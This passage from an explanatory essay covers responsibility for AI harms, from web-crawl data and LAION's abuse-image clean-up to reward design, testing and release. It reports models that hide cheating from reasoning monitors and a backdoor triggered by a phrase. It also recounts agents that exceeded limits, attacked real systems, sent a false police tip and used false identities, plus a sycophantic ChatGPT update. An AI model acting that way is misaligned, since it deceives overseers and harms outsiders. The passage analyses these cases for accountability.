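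Baack concludes that Common Crawl and the developers share responsibility, but dividing it according to what each can do is more useful. Developers know what their model is for, so they should decide what is unsafe for it and test their filters. Only Common Crawl can describe what its crawler missed. When a user of its mailing list asked whether it had a datasheet, an engineer replied with a list of precautions and said that the obstacle to better documentation was a lack of time rather than unwillingness (*Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, 2022).

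Only Common Crawl can delete pages from its archive, and it says it cannot do so fully. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools, but the old files stay as they were. Skrenta was responding to an investigation by The Atlantic. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the magazine found that many news sites load the full article before their code checks for a subscription, and that Common Crawl's program saves the whole text because it never runs that code. Skrenta denies that Common Crawl goes behind paywalls.

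The file format makes deletion difficult, but Common Crawl chose that format and could have planned for removals. Even if it rewrote every file, developers would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

### The LAION-5B case

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with its caption. LAION got the links from Common Crawl and used an existing model to select images that matched their captions. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on LAION's data.

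LAION knew that the web contains illegal images and ran filters to catch them. It had said on its chat server that there was "no guarantee" that it had removed everything, according to a report copied in the AI Incident Database. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, also quotes a warning on LAION's website against using the dataset for finished industrial products. LAION had therefore foreseen the danger in general terms, and any company that read the warning could have foreseen it too.

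David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, told Tech Policy Press that he began looking for child sexual abuse images in the dataset in about September 2023. Most American institutions cannot legally view such images, so his team compared hashes, short codes that identify image files, with databases kept by child-protection organisations. 404 Media reported that *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) listed 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The team had sent the images' web addresses to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

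LAION took down its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings that day, from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw usually warn the organisation that can fix it before they tell the press. The complaint is reasonable, even though Stanford had already alerted the bodies that get such images taken off the web.

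LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave it about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Stanford supplied more. LAION happened to have computed hashes for its own images in early 2023, to stop anyone from secretly swapping the pictures behind its links, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspect links. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. Many of those links were probably already dead. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

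The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 in two versions. One leaves out about 65 million entries that had both suspicious captions and a very high score from a classifier for unsafe images. The other leaves out about 176 million, including most of the pornography. Researchers now must state their affiliation before downloading either version. Matching can find only images that child-protection organisations already know about, and LAION's claim covers only those.

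The clean-up could not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel praised the clean-up but called for withdrawing the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. That version stayed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, until the company Runway removed it that same week. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old code.

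Old copies of the dataset also survived. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee yjernite told one user that they seemed to be hosting the original version and should update or remove it.

LAION says on its help page, *Questions, answered*, that Common Crawl did the crawling. It tells people who want their pictures removed that it stores only links, so "there is nothing to remove". LAION has no picture files to remove, but it did remove thousands of links when it had to, and a developer needs only a link to download a picture and train on it.

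### Consent and copyright

The Human Rights Watch pictures may have been legal, but the children in them had not agreed to appear in a training set. According to PBS, the Stanford report questioned whether developers should use even harmless photographs of children without consent. Copyright is a separate issue, because the owner of a picture or text is often not the person it shows or describes.

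Crawlers cannot ask billions of people for permission, so they rely on opt-outs. Website owners who object must block the crawlers or request removal themselves, and this usually affects only future crawls. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a public register of objectors that includes the BBC, Reuters and more than 900 news sites listed by one trade association. A second association, Digital Content Next, doubts that Common Crawl follows these instructions and sent a legal letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected work and delete what it holds.

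Common Crawl argues that copyright should apply when an AI system reproduces a protected work, not when a machine reads one. That would place almost all the responsibility on developers and deployers. Newspaper owners disagree, and are also suing developers. London Mercury's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* reports a case that the publishers of nearly 400 papers brought in June 2026.

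The largest payment so far concerned how a company obtained its data. Three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup in California ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a use that American copyright law allows without permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and sent that part of the case to trial. His order traced some of the downloads to one of the company's founders. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

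Anthropic could have bought the books for far less than it paid to settle, and it later did buy millions of books. Whoever approved the downloads made a very expensive decision at a step that many engineers would regard as routine. The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain its models, and it gave authors no right to refuse future use of their work.

Owners can object only if they know that a developer used their work. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market. In a template from the European Commission, they must name the main public datasets they used and say whether they trained on licensed, user or artificially generated data. Large companies must also list the top tenth of the websites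 they crawled, measured by amount of content, while smaller companies can list fewer. All companies must describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal material.

A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer crawled its site, but a novelist or a small blogger may learn nothing, because companies don't have to list individual works. Still, the rule places the duty on one identifiable company, the one that puts the model on the market, even if other organisations collected and filtered the data.

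### The people who label the data

Annotators write example answers, rate a model's replies, and mark text or pictures as acceptable or harmful. The developer writes their instructions, but annotators have to decide the cases the instructions do not cover. Other projects use a recorded fact as the label, such as medical spending as a substitute for medical need.

It can be hard to decide which text to filter out of a dataset. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that filters had flagged. The sample contained extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so this is not the filters' general error rate. One sentence advertising sex work was marked for removal because it treated the workers as objects, while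 a similar one was marked to be kept because removing it would make them invisible.

The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a text sounded natural. They agreed less on whether it was suitable for a model to produce, with a score of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether it was stereotyped, they agreed no more than they would by chance. A company that settles such questions by majority vote decides whose opinions count when it chooses the voters, and someone at the company should be responsible for that choice.

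Annotators rarely work for the developer. Perrigo's (2023) Time magazine article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, described workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm, who read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for detecting such text. The workers took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Some workers said the material had left them distressed. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

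Sama was the employer, so that answer has some merit. But OpenAI chose the material, the price and the supplier, and it could have required decent pay and counselling in the contract. Courts have begun to consider how far the client is responsible. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta owed them anything.

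The software firm's responsibility table has no entry for annotators' working conditions. The obvious person to take responsibility for them is the firm's head of data, who would choose the contractor.

### Data problems that appear late

Neglected data work can go unnoticed for a long time. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners working on high-stakes uses of AI, such as health care, farming and lending, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The paper describes data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes further problems downstream that grow over time. Ninety-two per cent of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project.

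Some cascades began when teams trained a model on clean data and then used it in messier conditions. Dust on a lens, fingerprints or bad lighting could spoil the model's input images. These problems took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, usually after deployment. Other cascades started when engineers made decisions that required expert knowledge, such as which medical records to discard. Missing documentation also forced teams to throw datasets away or collect them again.

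The interviews predate the boom in large language models and rely on practitioners' memories of their own projects, so the percentages may not hold for today's developers. The study's explanation is probably more durable. Engineers won recognition for better models but little for better data. Nurses, farmers and other field workers did much of the collecting on top of their own jobs, often without training or extra pay.

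## Training and testing the model

A better dataset does not guarantee a better model, because the engineers also decide what to score during training, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Even if the software firm pays for new example summaries that mention every part-time job, its CV assistant could learn to leave those jobs out.

### What people decide in training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them in small steps to improve a score that the engineers have chosen, called the objective. In pretraining, the objective is to predict text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), engineers usually minimise this quantity:

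loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is lower when the model confidently predicts the right token. The formula doesn't measure whether text is true or kind, so a model also lowers its loss by predicting the next line of a conspiracy theory.

Developers use post-training to try to make the model useful and well behaved. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the data used: vetted examples of instructions and responses, data on which answers people preferred, examples of tool use, and good solutions to mathematics problems. Vetting responses involves many decisions about what a good response is. Google also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

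A company can give the people who rate a model's answers different instructions for training and for testing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. If a model trained this way gives a helpful answer to a harmful request, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the instructions, even if every rater followed them.

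Engineers also decide when to stop training. To avoid paying people to rate millions of answers, they often train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training against a reward model goes on too long. They used one large model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained a language model to score well on them. The scores from the reward models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. An engineer who watches only the reward model's scores will stop too late. Someone has to keep checking the language model's answers with human raters and have the authority to go back to an earlier version.

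### How a reward goes wrong

Suppose the firm's lead engineer scores each summary like this:

R = Q − 0.02 × W

Q is a rater's mark out of 10, and W is the number of words. The firm wants short, accurate summaries, but the raters see only the summary, so they cannot tell when it omits a job. Mentioning a part-time job takes about 15 words, which lowers the score by 0.3 points, but it also makes the summary look slightly fuller, which raises the rater's mark by 0.1. The assistant therefore gains 0.2 points whenever it leaves out a part-time job, and over thousands of summaries it learns to do so, even though nobody at the firm told it to.

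The engineer can repair this by subtracting a point for each missing job. Mentioning the job then changes the reward by 0.1 − 0.3 + 1, a gain of 0.8. The repair works because someone noticed the omission and found a way to count it. But the penalty is also a new proxy. If the program that counts missing jobs only looks for each employer's name, the assistant can avoid the penalty with a bare list of employers.

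Responsibility is fairly easy to assign. The lead engineer chose the formula and could have predicted the result by asking what a rater without the CV would notice. A few recruiters comparing the highest-scoring summaries with the original CVs would have caught the problem in a day.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns its score through a shortcut that its designers did not want. For example, a coding model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement suggests that developers have some control over cheating, even if they never intend it to happen.

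### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text because it often shows when a model is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The run did not produce Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's safety documentation, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes it as a small existing run, "not part of any production model".

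During the run, words about hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

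In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

Although nobody decided to penalise the reasoning, somebody decided what text to send to the grader, or accepted a default, and could have looked at a few examples of that text before the run began. Anyone who knew the research could also have foreseen the effect. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had reported that an OpenAI model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Once the run had started, the useful check was to count shortcuts in the solutions.

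### Bad code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, as the software firm did to make its CV assistant. It can change much more than the skill the examples teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

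On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how often an ordinary user would notice such answers.

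The researchers also trained several comparison models. Models fine-tuned on secure code answered normally, and so did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer-security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the hostile answers. Another model was trained on insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. It gave hostile answers only when a question contained the phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed it.

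Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In affected models, they found a pattern of internal activity that ordinarily goes with morally dubious characters in text. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved an affected one. The model seems to have learned to act like a bad character, the sort who would hide a security hole from a customer. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

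Those researchers planted the bad examples on purpose, but a faulty reward can have the same effect. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, though no one had trained it to do so. The researchers had given it information about possible cheats, so the cheating was not entirely accidental. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear, which fits the result with the security class.

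Before Betley and colleagues published their findings, developers could hardly have foreseen that fine-tuning a model on careless code would make it produce hostile remarks about humanity. They can now foresee this risk, and the lead engineer could run a basic check in an afternoon by asking the model 50 questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, before and after fine-tuning. If 6 per cent of answers are bad, 50 questions will turn up at least one bad answer with a probability of 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 per cent. To find a hidden trigger, however, someone would probably have to inspect the training examples.

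Sometimes a model's bad behaviour comes from its pretraining data. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models threatened to blackmail people. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Presumably nobody selected those stories to teach a model about blackmail. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way, which suggests that a developer can correct some faults that come from pretraining data without starting again.

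### What a clean test result means

Engineers keep some data back from training so they can test the model on new cases. A good result suggests that the model has learned something general, as long as the test cases resemble those the model will handle in use and have not leaked into the training data.

A model can pass a test without any failures and still fail in use. Suppose the head of testing checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no invented jobs. The highest failure rate, p, that would still give a clean result one time in twenty solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p is about 1 per cent. If the firm's customers process 50,000 CVs a month, that could mean 500 applicants with an invented job. If only 12 of the 300 CVs came from nurses, the same calculation for nurses gives 22 per cent, so the test would provide almost no information about the failure rate for nurses, whatever the overall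 result.

The head of testing therefore has to decide which groups matter before collecting the test cases. Developers of facial analysis software learned this from a public audit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin tone. The table compares the mix in their collection with that in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of the time.

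| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of the *Gender Shades* photographs | Share of IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 59.4% |

A program's overall error rate is the average of its error rates for each group, weighted by each group's share of the test. IBM's program was wrong 12.1 per cent of the time with the *Gender Shades* mix of people, but the same group error rates would give only 5.1 per cent with the IJB-A mix. A team testing with the IJB-A mix could have reported about 95 per cent accuracy for a program that misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

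The companies named in the study quickly improved their systems. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the newer versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Megvii and from 34.7 to 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The bias was unintended, but it wasn't especially hard to find or reduce. Two researchers had found it with fewer than 1,300 photographs, and any of these companies could have done the same before release.

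A head of testing who tests by group must still choose a measure of fairness, and common measures can conflict. Testing by group also doesn't settle whether to sell the product at all. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender, although by then its program had become quite accurate on the *Gender Shades* photographs.

### Harms that are not on the list

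A test team looks for the failures it has thought of. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, and includes outside testing. These serious dangers are worth testing for, but a model could pass every one of those tests and still leave part-time jobs out of CV summaries.

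New tests often reveal things about models already in use. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors that text for signs of cheating. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

Fixing a known failure can also make a model look safer than it is. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, researchers writing on its Alignment Science Blog described four further kinds of failure. Their examples include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript, or coached a person to act for them. A developer that tested only for blackmail would have found none of these.

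Models also sometimes recognise a test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including one that gave the model a chance to attempt a murder. Haiku often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic therefore did not publish the full results, and said it did not trust them to show what the model would do in a real emergency. Anthropic was right to withhold a flattering score, but it learned less about the model than it had hoped.

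### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, during one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not contain one.

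Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay unacceptable. Their criticism is fair even for the last nine days, because the police could have searched their records for the tip before the review was finished.

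Whoever wrote those instructions did not intend to mislead a murder investigation. But many web pages have forms, and a model told to carry out tasks on random pages was bound to come across some. Anthropic could have blocked all form submissions or used saved copies of the pages.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this case and others in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

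Anthropic considers four earlier incidents much more serious. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

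The search for these incidents shows how much work a late check can take. Somebody could have discovered the open connection before the first test by trying to load a web page. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found the fourth only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside testing organisation. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as severe.

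The faulty set-up only partly explains the attacks. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic adds that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. The testers were responsible for the open connection, but the people who trained the model also had a problem to fix.

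In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was its routine, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed its routine on internet access.

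The testing company Trajectory Labs told about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents to find official answers, which do not exist, to questions from a mathematics benchmark, and never to give up. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents tried to get into the live website of Epoch AI, the non-profit research group behind the benchmark, and sent its staff 487 messages in three hours, some of them under false identities. Trajectory Labs told Epoch the next morning, and the two agreed to continue on a copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs was testing whether the agents would break rules to finish the task, so it had reason to expect that they might. It should have asked Epoch first and started with the copy.

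In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a program that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the program detects this behaviour, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline, dropped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems and modifying its training.

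Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the company that caused them. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing. Meanwhile, a company can add test safety to its responsibility table and name someone who must approve any test that could reach a real system, read the logs within days, and tell anyone affected.

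## Releasing, deploying and monitoring the system

Once testing is done, someone has to decide whether the system is good enough to release. The evidence is always incomplete, because testers can try only a small part of what users will do. After release, the deployer makes further decisions that the developer may never hear about, and both need a way to notice when things go wrong.

### The release decision

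OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company gathered before each update to ChatGPT. Staff scored the new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees talked to it and formed an impression. Safety tests covered, for example, its answers to questions about suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company studied their ratings and usage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds outside research, market analysis, experience with deployed models, and investigations of earlier incidents to these sources.

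Of this evidence, only the safety tests could stop a launch in early 2025, and they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Results on deception and hallucination (confident false statements) served mainly to track progress, so OpenAI was measuring these faults without having decided how much was too much. The software firm's head of testing can avoid this by writing down the pass marks before the results arrive, for instance that no more than one summary in 200 may omit a job. People will be tempted to accept a worse rate, such as one in eight, when the launch date is near.

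Most employees can object to a release but can't veto it. OpenAI (2026) publishes a policy that protects staff who raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules. Such a policy makes managers more likely to hear bad news, but they may still go ahead with the release. Customers of the system and the people it will make decisions about usually have no say before the launch.

How serious a wrong decision is depends partly on how the model is released. A hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on the developer's computers and reaches users over the internet, so the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and Facchini notes that Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter but the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can later remove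 the file but cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. When Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

Downloadable weights let a deployer decide when its model changes, so its test results remain valid for as long as it keeps the same copy. A customer of a hosted model gets fixes quickly but also gets changes it did not ask for. A developer should want stronger evidence before publishing weights, because it cannot reverse the decision. It could offer the model as a hosted service for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears.

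Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo the decisions already made with it. A bank can stop using a faulty model overnight, but it still has to find the customers it refused loans based on the model's output.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

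OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and decides how much weight to give each. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

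An invented example shows how a small adjustment can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the reward, the two answers earn:

frank = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer gets a higher reward once w is above one third. An engineer may think raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 is a minor change, but it reverses which answer the training favours.

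The fixed tests looked good and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but neither result gave much reassurance about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The A/B test measured users' approval, which the new signal had also rewarded in training, so a flattering model ought to do well on it.

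Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results from users, and it launched the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and would have been impossible if users had downloaded the model's weights.

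OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. These changes are sensible, and the first would have changed the outcome if managers had applied it in April.

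Nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, but staff had already named this kind of unintended consequence. Assigning responsibility is unusually easy here because one company chose the reward, ran the tests and released the model. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback. But its account does not identify who decided to launch despite the testers' doubts, so outsiders can hold only the company responsible.

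### What the deployer decides

Most business software passes through a deployer before it affects anyone. A retailer that buys the software firm's CV assistant has to decide at least these things:

- Purpose. The assistant might help recruiters read CVs faster, or it might replace reading them.
- Instructions. A line such as "mention only relevant experience" may bring back the missing part-time jobs that the developer has just repaired.
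- Users. Trained recruiters will use a summary differently from a shop manager who hires twice a year.
- Thresholds. If the assistant attaches a confidence score to each summary, the retailer chooses the score below which a recruiter must open the CV. A high threshold might send 300 of 2,000 CVs to a recruiter and a low one only 40, with more mistakes getting through.
- Human review. Someone may check the output, and the retailer decides what they see and whether they can overrule it.
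- Complaints. An applicant needs an address to write to, and the person who answers needs access to the CV, the summary and the decision.

A model that passes its developer's tests can still cause harm when it is used for something else. Suppose the retailer's personnel department uses the assistant to summarise staff files when choosing whom to make redundant. An accurate summary may mention a long sick leave, which could count against the employee. The developer tested the assistant on CVs, which rarely mention sick leave, so the developer never had to decide how the assistant should handle it. If the licence forbids this use, the retailer is mostly to blame, but if the sales brochure promises summaries of "any personnel document", the software firm shares the blame.

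This was also part of the sycophancy episode. OpenAI said that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not treated as a main concern. A model's tendency to agree too readily, which is a nuisance when it helps draft an advertisement, can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking their medicine.

Ordinary use can also harm people who have nothing to do with the system. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), describes an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. Its user only wanted a place in a class and had not approved the removal. Booking software that blocked changes to other people's places would have prevented the harm, but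 its makers probably didn't expect a customer's AI assistant to attempt such changes.

### Why a human reviewer may catch little

Deployers often answer such worries by promising that a person checks every decision. Suppose the retailer requires a recruiter to review each rejection. If the product rejects 1,500 applicants for one job and the recruiter has three hours, each applicant gets about seven seconds, which is too short to read a CV. If the recruiter sees only the summary, they could not tell that a job is missing from it even with an hour per applicant. And if disagreeing requires a written explanation while agreeing takes one click, a busy recruiter will usually agree.

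Good performance makes the problem worse. A recruiter who has checked 99 summaries in a row and found them all correct will probably read the next one less carefully.

The retailer can measure how many errors its review catches by planting some. It removes one job from each of 50 summaries, puts them in the normal queue, and counts how many the recruiters send back. If they return 12, the retailer should assume that the review misses roughly three in four real errors of this kind. It should not count such a weak review as a safeguard when deciding how much testing to do.

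Reviewers can also miss bias when they see only the cases a model recommends. In Facchini's simulated investment screen, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,400 more than other funded founders. For its successor a year later, the difference was only €9,400, but the successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often than the others, up from 7 points. A partner at an investment fund who reviewed only the recommended deals would have seen the gap in amounts shrink. Even a careful partner could not have found the larger bias in funding rates, because the rejected founders would not have been among those deals. No human reviewers took part in the study, so it cannot show how real ones behave.

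Finally, a reviewer may notice the fault but lack the authority to act on it, as happened with the testers who disliked the GPT-4o update.

### How long a fairness audit stays true

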